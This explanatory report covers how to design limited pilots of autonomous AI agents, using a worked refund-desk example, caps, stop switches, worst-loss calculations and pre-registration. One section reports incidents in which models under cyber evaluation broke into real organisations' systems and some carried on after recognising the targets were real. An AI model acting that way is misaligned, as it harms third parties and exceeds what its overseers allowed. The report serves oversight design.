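# Designing limited pilots of autonomous AI agents to test delegation

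## What is a limited pilot of an AI agent, and what can it settle?

A limited pilot of an AI agent is a trial in which an organisation lets the agent do a small part of the organisation's real work before deciding whether to hand over more. The organisation limits the number of cases, the length of the trial, the agent's permissions and the harm it could do. The trial ends with a decision about the agent's authority, which distinguishes it from an open-ended experiment.

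In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments. Published definitions differ mainly in how much independence they require. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford survey of workers and AI experts, count a system as an agent only if it designs its own workflow. Many agents in use would not meet that requirement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of steps in advance, and 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The tools a system can use matter more to the design of a pilot than whether it counts as an agent, because a system that can send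 payments needs a trial whether or not it plans its own steps.

Delegation means giving the agent authority to act on a class of cases without a person deciding each one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add responsibility and accountability, meaning that somebody must answer for the outcome. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which deals with access control for agents, distinguishes conditional delegation, which holds only while stated conditions are met, from temporal delegation, which expires at a set time. A limited pilot normally uses both. For example, the agent may decide refunds of a certain kind until the end of the quarter.

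In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These are individual respondents' answers about their employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, warns against reading them as a count of firms. An organisation scaling agents in one function may not be scaling them in others. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the share scaling agents at 12% for IT, the highest of any function in the same survey, and 3% for manufacturing. The share of respondents who credit AI with any effect on earnings has not changed in a year.

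Organisations often scale up an agent without first making the comparison needed to judge whether they should. Only 39% of the practitioners Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Another 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. This is partly because the old process may combine staff, procedures and legacy software that nobody ever measured as a whole. Organisations can use a pilot to measure that process.

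### Demonstrations, benchmarks and rollouts

In a demonstration, someone, usually the supplier, picks a few cases and the agent completes them. This proves the agent can do the task at least once. It can't be used to estimate the error rate, because the cases were chosen to go well, or the cost, because nobody times the preparation.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It gives a success rate and lets a buyer compare models under equal conditions. One of the more realistic examples is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the results of models and people without knowing which was which. But the tasks are fully specified, each model gets one attempt with no back-and-forth, and the set leaves out proprietary software, personal data and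 communication between people. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out the context for itself. A customer service desk has to handle what the benchmark leaves out, such as customers who forget their order number and a payment system that no outside test has covered.

*Queue & AI* (2026), a model of how AI changes the flow of work, points out that a benchmark score also does not translate one-to-one into three quantities a manager needs: review time, errors that survive review, and the rework those errors cause. Two desks could buy the same agent and get different values for all three.

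A full rollout produces all these numbers on real cases, but by the time anyone has counted the errors, the agent has made them across the full caseload. If the staff have moved to other work, there is nobody left to compare the agent with.

A limited pilot can measure the agent's errors and cost per case on the organisation's own work and compare them with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same kind of cases under the same standard. The results hold for that kind of case, version of the agent and amount of checking. They are weakest on rare events, because a few hundred cases without an error cannot rule out one that occurs once in several thousand.

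### The refund example

The worked calculations that follow all use an invented retailer. Its refund desk receives 4,000 requests a month, and staff time costs £30 an hour. Three quarters of the requests are routine, and the rest are hard requests, which take a person more than twice as long and go wrong more often.

| | Routine | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
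| Staff time per request | 9 min 20 s | 20 min | 12 min |
| Staff cost per request | £4.67 | £10 | £6 |
| Staff cost a month | £14,000 | £10,000 | £24,000 |
| Staff error rate | 2.4% | 8.8% | 4% |
| Staff errors a month | 72 | 88 | 160 |

An ordinary error costs the retailer £40. A serious error is an undue payment above £500 or a disclosure of another customer's data. The retailer counts serious errors separately and requires their rate in the pilot to stay below a limit set beforehand.

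The agent costs £0.50 a request. It escalates the hard quarter of requests, passing them to a person. In general, a rule, the customer or a supervisor can also start an escalation. Each staff review of one of the agent's decisions takes four minutes and costs £2.

### Why safety and value belong in one trial

On these figures, the agent appears to halve the month's bill, from £24,000 to £12,000. It handles 4,000 requests for £2,000, and staff deal with the 1,000 hard ones for £10,000. If staff also review each of the 3,000 decisions the agent makes itself, that costs another £6,000, which is half the saving.

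Staff review makes the agent safer but more expensive. Suppose the retailer's finance team times the agent working alone and reports a saving of £12,000, while the compliance team counts the errors that reach customers when staff approve every decision, and finds few. Both teams measured correctly, but the retailer can't have both the £12,000 saving and the low error rate, because the saving was measured without the review that kept errors low.

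At £40 an error, 300 additional ordinary errors a month would cancel the whole £12,000 saving. That is ten more errors per hundred routine requests, on top of the 2.4 that staff already make. With every decision under review, the saving is smaller, and 150 additional errors a month would cancel it. Each saving has to be compared with the errors made under the same arrangement, and a single serious error might outweigh either saving.

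Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, builds a general measure on this reasoning. He divides the time a tool saves per task by the number of additional errors per task that reach the user. The result is the correction time per error that would cancel out the time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Without the error count, the 18-minute saving is not enough to decide whether to use the tool.

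He gives the example of two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and accepts it without checking it, finishing in six minutes. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster because they left the two wrong figures for somebody else to find.

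GDPval shows how much of a model's speed advantage can be lost to reviewing its work and redoing what fails. Patwardhan and colleagues first compared the time a model needs to produce an output with the time an expert needs for the whole task, and found GPT-5 was 90 times faster. They then added the expert's time to review each output, and the full human time for every task where the output was not good enough. GPT-5 met the standard in 39% of cases, so the expert still did 61% of the tasks by hand, and the speedup fell to 1.12 times. Letting the expert ask the model again after each failure raised it to 1.39 times. The older GPT-4o was 327 times faster by the first measure, but with one attempt followed by review, it made the expert slower than working alone (0.87 times the speed).

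Stronger models have appeared since, and the figure rises as more outputs pass review. But even if every output passed, the expert would still have to read it, and Lijo calculates from the same data that review time alone caps the gain for GPT-5 at 3.6 times. To exceed that, the organisation must review faster or review less, and either change may alter the number of errors that get through. The GDPval calculation does not account for this, because it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

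A pilot can't measure review once and add the result to any later estimate, because reviewers may check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs against company filings, with nine figures in each brief. When he told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When he told it that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer was a model following stated costs, so the size of the effect can't be applied directly to people. Still, the experiment is a good reason to record review time and missed errors on the same cases, with the reviewers who will do the job after the pilot.

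For some work, the joint result will favour staff over the agent, and a pilot that shows this has succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues note that when mistakes have grave consequences, the cost of rigorous monitoring can make a person cheaper than an agent.

### Four degrees of autonomy

How much review an agent gets is therefore part of what the pilot tests, and it needs fixed terms. Several scales describe how a person and a machine share a task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. It adopts a newer five-level scale, on which the user's role ranges from operator, who directs every action, to observer, who can only monitor. For a pilot, it is enough to specify when a person reviews a decision, because this determines the cost of review and which errors reach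 the customer. Four degrees of review cover the usual cases.

The first is *shadow running*. The agent decides real cases, but the organisation only records its decisions and people do the work as before, so the agent's errors cannot reach a customer. The retailer pays £24,000 for staff and £2,000 for the agent, plus the time of whoever marks the recorded decisions. It can then compare the agent with its staff on identical requests. Shadow running cannot show how customers would respond to the agent's decisions, or how carefully staff would check proposals that they could simply approve.

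Under *approval before action*, a person must accept each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. The monthly cost is £18,000, excluding the work of redoing decisions that staff reject. The value of this review depends on how carefully staff check each decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the source of the five-level scale, lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of designs in which the agent asks for permission. If reviewers click through in twenty seconds, each review costs much less than £2 but may catch very little.

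Under *review after action of every case*, the agent's decisions take effect at once and people check all of them later. The reviewers do the same work as before, so the cost stays at £18,000. Customers get faster answers, but the retailer accepts that an error stands until a reviewer reaches it. Whether that is tolerable depends on the error. Staff can reverse a wrongly refused refund the next morning, but they can't undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another.

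The fourth degree is *review of a sample*, which brings the larger saving. If the retailer checks one decision in ten, it pays for 300 reviews instead of 3,000, and the bill falls to £12,600. Most errors outside the sample will stay undiscovered unless a customer complains. The review becomes an audit, which estimates how often errors occur instead of catching most of them. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine sampling with a filter. A second AI model rates its confidence in each output, and the teams send the doubtful outputs to experts and draw a random sample of the rest.

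Organisations usually move through these degrees in order, as Utah does in its pilots of AI prescription renewal, and a single pilot may cover more than one. For the retailer, moving from checking every decision to checking a tenth of them is worth £5,400 a month. The evidence to justify that move has to come from the earlier degrees, while somebody still looks at every case.

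## Which work should be delegated first, and what limits are set on the agent?

The best work to delegate first is work that needs an AI agent and where the organisation can count, reverse and tolerate mistakes. Ordinary software with fixed rules serves some tasks better, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). If the retailer refunded every unopened item returned within 30 days, a simple program could decide those requests. An agent is worth testing when deciding a request requires reading what the customer wrote.

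### Choosing the work

The task needs enough volume for errors to show up. The refund desk's staff make 72 errors a month on routine requests, which is enough to compare with the agent's. A team with 50 such requests a month would make about one error a month, so the pilot would probably end before anyone could tell whether the agent did better or worse.

A second person must also be able to check the answer. Two experienced employees who see the order, the customer's message and the refund policy should usually reach the same verdict. If they often disagree, the agent's measured error rate will depend on who marked its decisions. The retailer can easily test this by having two people separately mark the same 50 old requests. Goodwill payments to upset customers might well fail this test, because the amount is a matter of judgement.

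Reversible actions come next. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, are also hard to reverse. At the refund desk, staff can recover a refund that was not due only if the customer cooperates.

The loss from any single case should have a known upper limit. A low average loss per error is not enough if one error in a thousand costs £50,000. A refund can't exceed the price of the order, but a claim for an injury caused by a faulty product has no such limit, so the retailer should keep those claims away from the agent.

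Finally, people should already be doing the work. They provide the human baseline, and they can take the work back if the retailer has to stop the agent.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company described in an IMDA case study, applied similar tests to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and other low-risk requests, which make up 60% of the total, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports that it saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system. The case study gives no error rate,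 so readers can't tell whether Dayos set the boundaries between tiers in the right place.

If several tasks pass, the organisation can start with one its staff would like to hand over, since the same staff will have to check the agent. In a survey by Shao and colleagues, workers favoured automating 46.1% of 844 tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. The researchers place a task in a "green light" zone if workers want to hand it over and experts think agents can do it. The experts agreed only moderately about what agents can do, so their ratings are better for choosing a task to test than for deciding whether to delegate it.

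Customers also have preferences about what is delegated. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health matters, and many wanted a person to keep the final say. But they were judging agents that would work for them, and customers may feel differently about an agent that works for the shop.

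### What easy work can teach

These tests favour easy, safe work, and a manager could object that everyone expected the agent to handle that. The retailer would learn more from the hard requests, on which staff err 8.8% of the time. A good result on routine requests is weak evidence that the agent can handle hard ones, which may involve problems it has not encountered, such as a missing receipt or conflicting accounts of what happened.

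The objection is correct about error rates. But a pilot on routine work also tests whether the limits hold, whether the logs are complete and whether reviewers can keep up. The retailer would have to learn all this for hard requests too, and mistakes made while learning it do less harm on routine ones. Routine requests also account for more than half the monthly bill, so delegating them may be worthwhile even if the agent never handles harder ones.

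Delegating easy work first also carries a risk. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. Reviewers who have approved thousands of correct routine decisions may be poorly prepared for the first hard ones.

The retailer can shadow run the agent on hard requests to learn how it handles them without delegating them. The agent already reads all 4,000 requests, so it can record what it would have decided on a hard one before passing it to staff, who decide without seeing its answer. Marking 100 of these recorded decisions gives a first estimate of the agent's error rate on hard requests, and costs £1,000 even if each takes the full 20 minutes that the request itself takes.

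### Setting the limits

The retailer can limit refunds to £500 more reliably through its payment system than by instructing the agent. The agent might misread an instruction, lose track of it in a long exchange or abandon it when a customer argues well, but a payment system that rejects refunds above £500 blocks them whatever the agent decides. IMDA recommends building limits into the system wherever possible, and adding monitoring or human review where an instruction is the only option.

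The first limit is a list of eligible cases. The agent may decide a request only if it concerns a single order from the last 90 days and a refund of up to £500 to the original payment card. Software checks these conditions before any decision takes effect, and staff handle all other requests. Utah's prescription pilots set the same kind of limit with a list of eligible drugs.

For these cases the agent has to read one customer's order, payment and message, and write a refund or a refusal. It does not need to search the customer database or change an address. IMDA calls granting an agent only what the task requires "least privilege". Even if it changes nothing, an agent that can read every customer's record can disclose any of them.

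When Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, in many cases it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it classified them as relevant. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, avoids the problem in its payroll agent by never giving it salary figures or bank details. The agent works with reference numbers, and a separate secure system handles the sensitive data.

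The agent also needs its own account. If it uses an employee's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment, and blocking the agent also locks out the employee. IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a responsible person or department, and giving the agent no more authority than the person who authorised it has. The retailer can set the account to expire on the last day of the pilot, so that extending the pilot requires a decision.

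Caps on the value and number of actions limit how much damage the agent can do before someone intervenes. A value cap should apply to each order's total as well as to each payment, or the agent could get around the cap by paying out £900 in two instalments.

Any supervisor on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking the IT department. Stopping it has to block payments already in the queue as well as new decisions. At 30 refunds an hour, a ten-minute delay lets through five more refunds, worth up to £2,500. The agent should also stop when its supervisors can't be reached. IMDA likewise recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails.

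Some actions can be undone only if a way to do so is built in beforehand. If the retailer holds each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, staff can cancel a wrong one without asking the customer to return the money. The customer waits a day longer, which offsets some of the time the agent saves. A disclosure can't be undone once it has been sent, so the agent should send only standard messages, with no free text.

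### The worst loss before anyone notices

The caps make it possible to calculate the most the agent could lose before a person steps in:

worst loss = cap per action × actions per hour × hours until someone notices

This assumes that every action goes wrong at the highest permitted value. Ordinary mistakes don't cause that, but a faulty software update might, or a group of customers who discover wording that gets any refund approved.

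The retailer's 3,000 routine requests arrive over about 160 working hours a month, or 19 an hour. A cap of 30 an hour leaves room for busy periods. Without the cap, an agent might issue a refund every six seconds, and if it ran overnight, 16 hours could pass before anyone looked at the log.

| Arrangement | Cap per refund | Refunds an hour | Hours until noticed | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
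| No rate cap, log read next morning | £500 | 600 | 16 | £4,800,000 |
| Rate cap, log read next morning | £500 | 30 | 16 | £240,000 |
| Rate cap, log read every two hours | £500 | 30 | 2 | £30,000 |

The rate cap removes 95% of the possible loss and barely affects normal work. Reading the log every two hours during the day and switching the agent off at night remove most of the rest. But a possible loss of £30,000 is still two and a half times the largest monthly saving the agent could bring.

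A ceiling on the day's total refunds can reduce the possible loss further. Suppose routine refunds average £50. With 150 requests a day, the agent would pay out at most £7,500 on a normal day, so the retailer sets the ceiling at £10,000. A fault that paid £500 every time would reach the ceiling after 20 refunds, or 40 minutes. The agent should then stay off until a person restarts it. If the ceiling reset each morning, a fault that nobody noticed for three days would cost £30,000. Terminal 3 sets such a ceiling before each monthly payroll run, at the total of base salaries plus a margin.

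The same calculation works for personal data. If the agent can open 30 customer records an hour and nobody checks its work for two hours, it could expose the data of 60 customers. The pilot needs a separate cap on how many records the agent can open, because a limit on refunds doesn't restrict what it reads.

The number of hours until someone notices is the least certain value in the formula. The retailer can measure it by having a supervisor enter a wrong refund under the agent's account, without warning the staff who watch the log, and timing how long someone takes to report it.

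### Limits that nobody had tested

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been asked to break into a fictional company's network as an exercise. Anthropic's instructions said they had no internet access, but the connection was open without Anthropic or Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, knowing it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

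In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

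The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. In the worst-loss formula, the time until someone noticed was therefore about three months.

A refund agent is very different from these models, which were instructed to attack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but it was still discussing an independent review when it published. The failed boundary matters for a pilot because the isolation existed only in the prompt and in the two companies' understanding of the set-up, not in the network. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every route to the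 internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic also could not count on its models to notice that the limit was missing. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system it had entered was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and rejected it. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

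The six runs that caused harm amount to about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. A pilot of a few thousand refunds could easily finish without the agent running into a missing limit, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the limit existed. The retailer has to test each limit deliberately. IMDA recommends attempting the forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work.

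A person should make these attempts using the agent's credentials. If the tester instead asks the agent to exceed its cap and the agent declines, the retailer won't learn whether the payment system would have stopped it.

| Limit | Setting at the refund desk | Test before the first live request |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases | One order, last 90 days, original card | Submit requests that break each condition |
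| Permissions | Only the requesting customer's records | Try to open another customer's order |
| Cap on value | £500 an order | Try £501, then two refunds of £300 on one order |
| Caps on volume | 30 refunds an hour, £10,000 a day | Try a 31st refund, then one that exceeds the daily total |
| Credentials | Own account, expires with the pilot | Set the expiry date to yesterday and log in |
| Stop switch | Any supervisor on duty | Press it with refunds in the queue and count those that go out |
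| Undo | 24-hour hold on payments | Cancel a held refund and confirm that no money leaves |

The consultancy Knovel Engineering ran a more demanding version of the permissions test on an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Its testers logged into accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts were not authorised to access, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Indirect questions matter because an agent that refuses a direct request may still reveal the answer in a summary.

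The retailer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the agent's tools or the payment system. IMDA treats such changes as reasons for a new review, because a small change in one part of a complex system can have large effects elsewhere.

### What regulators ask for

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it guides organisations on limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls, and preparing the people who use the agents. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate, so it sets no figure for an acceptable worst loss.

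It does recommend a gradual rollout that limits who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, restricted all three when it introduced coding agents. It began with its own developers, kept the agents away from critical systems and barred connections to outside tools. It prepared central logging and a list of approved connections before it began widening access to other agencies.

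Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for some trials. Providers may test certain high-risk AI systems on real cases before putting them on the market, but they need an approved testing plan. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants must generally give informed consent beforehand. The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* requires that they first receive clear information about the test's purpose and any inconvenience to them.

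Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer needs no such approval. It could still adopt the time limit and the reversibility requirement. Requiring consent would be harder, because customers who agree to deal with an agent may have simpler requests than those who refuse, and the pilot would then test the agent on an easier mix of cases.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the EU AI Act to add *Article 60a*, which allows member states to permit real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. The provider must agree a testing plan with the authorities, covering the objectives, methods, population, duration and monitoring. Article 60a carries over Article 60's rules on consent, duration and qualified oversight, but not its rule on reversibility. That may be because some actions, such as braking in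 a car, can't be undone. Safety during these tests has to come from the plan, the supervision and the existing product rules.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing. Financial firms that are ready to use an AI system in the market can apply to test it with the regulator's support, and they remain bound by ordinary financial services rules during the test.

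## What should be fixed in writing before the pilot starts?

Before the agent decides its first live request, the organisation should write down what it will measure, which results count as a pass, and who decides what happens next. Researchers call this pre-registration, which Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, defines as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before collecting data. A company doesn't need to publish its plan, but it should date it and leave a copy with someone who gains nothing from a good result, such as an internal auditor.

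Psychologists took up the practice after many published findings failed to hold up. In a project reported in 2015, researchers repeated many published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Vaccaro attributes the problem largely to flexible and often undisclosed choices about data, analysis and reporting, which can produce false findings even when nobody means to mislead.

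### What goes wrong without a written plan

The refund desk could judge its agent by many measures, such as error rate, speed, customer ratings, complaints, and the share of requests closed without a person. Suppose the agent is no better than staff on any of ten such measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the measures are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show an improvement. A project manager who chooses the measure after the pilot will therefore often be able to report an improvement that is only luck.

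People tend to loosen a pass mark when a result falls just short. Suppose the retailer has agreed to accept an error rate one percentage point above its staff's, and the agent's rate is 1.3 points above. Somebody will suggest that 1.5 points would still be tolerable, and perhaps it would, since the extra errors would cost £1,800 a month. But nobody suggests a stricter limit when the agent passes easily, so the changes all favour the agent. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a proposal for deciding when AI systems may be deployed, treats this as selection bias and recommends fixing the thresholds before anyone sees results.

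Stopping on a good week can do even more damage. Staff err on 2.4% of routine requests, so the retailer's limit for the agent is 3.4%. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 3.9%. If the retailer checks 750 decisions a week, the measured error rate will be 3.4% or less about one week in four, by chance. A manager who can end the pilot after any of eight weeks, and report only that week, has roughly a 90% chance of being able to report a pass.

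AI makes these faults easier to commit. Vaccaro ran 2,430 variants of one psychological experiment on language models, changing the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The experiment measured anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number has on a later estimate. Depending on the variant, the models showed a strong human-like effect, no effect, or the reverse effect.

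The retailer could make the same mistake by accident. If its developers run last month's requests through fifteen versions of the agent's instructions and keep the best, that version's score will be partly luck. Trying fifteen versions is reasonable, but the pilot should then count only new requests. Vaccaro also recommends recording how many versions the developers tried, so readers can judge how hard they searched for a good result.

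Vaccaro argues that low costs make it easy to run many versions of an experiment and report only some of them. This was a reply to some economists who see little point in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. A live pilot is expensive to repeat, but the argument still applies to the shadow runs and tests on old requests that precede it, because those are cheap.

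### What the document contains

At the refund desk, the plan fits on a page.

| Item | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | On routine requests, the agent meets all three pass marks |
| Unit of analysis | One request, from the customer's first message to the final decision |
| Primary metrics | Serious error rate, ordinary error rate, total cost per request |
| Secondary metrics | Response time, complaints, share of requests escalated |
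| Pass marks | Serious errors below 0.2%; ordinary errors on routine requests no more than 1 percentage point above staff; total cost at least £1 a request lower |
| Stopping rules | Pause after any serious error; end early only if the agent can no longer pass |
| Judges | Two experienced employees from outside the project, marking separately; a third settles disagreements |
| Change to the agent | Anything that could alter a decision, including the model, instructions, settings, tools and refund policy |
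| Decision | The head of customer service decides within ten working days of the last marked request |

The unit of analysis can determine the result. Suppose 1,000 requests generate 1,400 messages, and the agent makes 34 errors. The error rate is 3.4% of requests, which is right at the limit, but 2.4% of messages, which looks as good as the staff's.

Each metric also needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. The retailer defines an ordinary error as a decision that the refund policy did not support, given what the agent could see at the time. This includes wrong refusals as well as wrong payments. The judges mark the agent's decision before any reviewer corrects it, because the retailer wants to know whether it can reduce the review. For the cost calculation, the retailer counts the errors that reached customers.

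Secondary metrics can explain a result but can't rescue one. If the agent answers in two minutes and fails on errors, it has failed.

The stopping rules deliberately make it harder to stop early for a good result than for harm, because only stopping for a good result can lead the retailer to approve a bad agent. The plan should also name the people who may see results before the pilot ends, since a manager who sees the weekly error rate will be tempted to act on it.

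*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, also recommends that evaluators record the result they expect and test the scoring before they start. For the retailer, testing the scoring means having the two judges mark fifty old requests with the real marking sheet, so that any disagreement about what counts as an error shows up before the pilot.

The plan should name who will decide what happens after the pilot and set a deadline for that decision, so that the pilot doesn't become a rollout just because nobody ended it. It should also state what follows a pass, a fail and an unclear result. Utah's agreements on prescription renewal similarly set conditions for each step towards less review.

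### Pricing an error or capping it

An organisation can add the cost of errors to the agent's other costs and accept the agent if it still saves money. Or it can set a maximum error rate and reject the agent if it exceeds that rate, however much money it saves.

The retailer prices ordinary errors at £40 each, which brings the average full cost of a request handled by staff to £7.60. To pass, the agent must bring that average down to £6.60 across all 4,000 requests, including the hard ones it escalates, because the retailer also pays for the agent to read those. The figures in the table are based on three assumptions: the agent errs on 3.4% of routine requests, reviewers catch none of those errors, and staff still make 88 errors a month on hard requests.

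| | Staff only | Agent, every decision reviewed | Agent, one in ten reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, agent and review | £24,000 | £18,000 | £12,600 |
| Ordinary errors | 160 | 190 | 190 |
| Cost of those errors | £6,400 | £7,600 | £7,600 |
| Total per request | £7.60 | £6.40 | £5.05 |
| Saving per request | – | £1.20 | £2.55 |
| Routine error rate at which the saving falls to £1 | – | 4.1% | 8.6% |

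The last row shows that, with review of a sample, the agent could err on 8.6% of routine requests, more than three times the staff's rate, and still save £1 a request. The £40 covers only the retailer's own cost, not the money a customer loses when wrongly refused a refund. The retailer therefore doesn't rely on price alone. It also sets a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point, which is the largest shortfall against the human baseline that it has agreed in advance to accept.

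Serious errors have a cap but no assigned cost, mainly because nobody can estimate their cost reliably. If disclosing a customer's data cost the retailer £500, the agent would still save money even with several disclosures a month. At £50,000, one disclosure would cancel almost five months of savings. Whoever chose the figure would in effect decide the pilot's result. These errors are also too rare for a short trial to give a stable average cost, and most of the harm falls on people who get none of the savings.

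Caps are open to reasonable objections. Any cap puts an implicit price on errors, because it sets the point at which the organisation gives up the savings to avoid more of them. A cap set without looking at the staff's record might also reject an agent that makes fewer serious errors than they do. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* recommends stating this trade-off openly, since any such threshold will sometimes block a safe system or let a risky one through. The retailer should at least find out how often its staff make serious errors before it settles on 0.2%.

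At full volume, an error rate just below 0.2% would still allow five serious errors a month, which few managers would accept. The limit is set at 0.2% because verifying a stricter one would take many more cases than a limited pilot can provide. Because this limit is so loose, every serious error also pauses the agent. An undue payment above £500 would be especially alarming, because the payment system is supposed to make it impossible.

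### The IDx-DR trial

In 2017 the company IDx tested IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The system was meant to work without a doctor interpreting the images, so the trial had to show that it could be trusted alone. The trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

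The two main metrics were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the most important failure, which is missing people who have the disease. Of the 819 participants in the main analysis, 621 did not have the disease at the level the system was meant to detect, so a system that cleared everybody would have been right 76% of the time.

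The plan set a target and a minimum for each metric. The researchers aimed for a sensitivity of 85%, and the data had to rule out a true value below 75%. For specificity, the target was 82.5% and the minimum was 77.5%. Each statistical test allowed at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose true value was only at the minimum. The system had to pass both tests, so good specificity could not make up for missed disease.

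IDx paid for the trial but had no access to the system while it ran. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final. The experts who graded the comparison images did not see the system's answers, and nobody analysed interim results. The protocol also provided for a change in recruitment. Midway through the trial, a statistician who could not see the system's answers switched recruitment to higher-risk patients to find enough people with the disease, and the specificity calculation corrected for the change.

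The system detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both results exceeded the values the trial had to rule out. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty.

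The paper presents 85% as the endpoint that the system exceeded, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial showed only that the true sensitivity was above 75%. The researchers' worst-case calculation assumes that the system was wrong about all forty participants who had no completed expert grading. Its sensitivity would then have been 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. That result would pass if the requirement were to rule out 75%, but fail if it were to reach 85%.

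The retailer has to make the same choice. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI research agents, uses a strict version of the rule:

lower confidence bound of (agent's result − baseline) ≥ smallest useful gain

Suppose the pilot finds a saving of £1.20 a request, with a confidence interval of £0.90 to £1.50. The average is above the £1 threshold, but the agent fails because the true saving might be only £0.90. For serious errors, the retailer uses the upper bound of the error rate, which must be below 0.2%. Using these bounds makes the test harder to pass than comparing averages would, and largely determines how many cases the pilot needs.

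The IDx-DR trial is a good model for the safety part of a pilot, but it had no pass mark for cost and no human baseline in which doctors examined the same patients under the same conditions.

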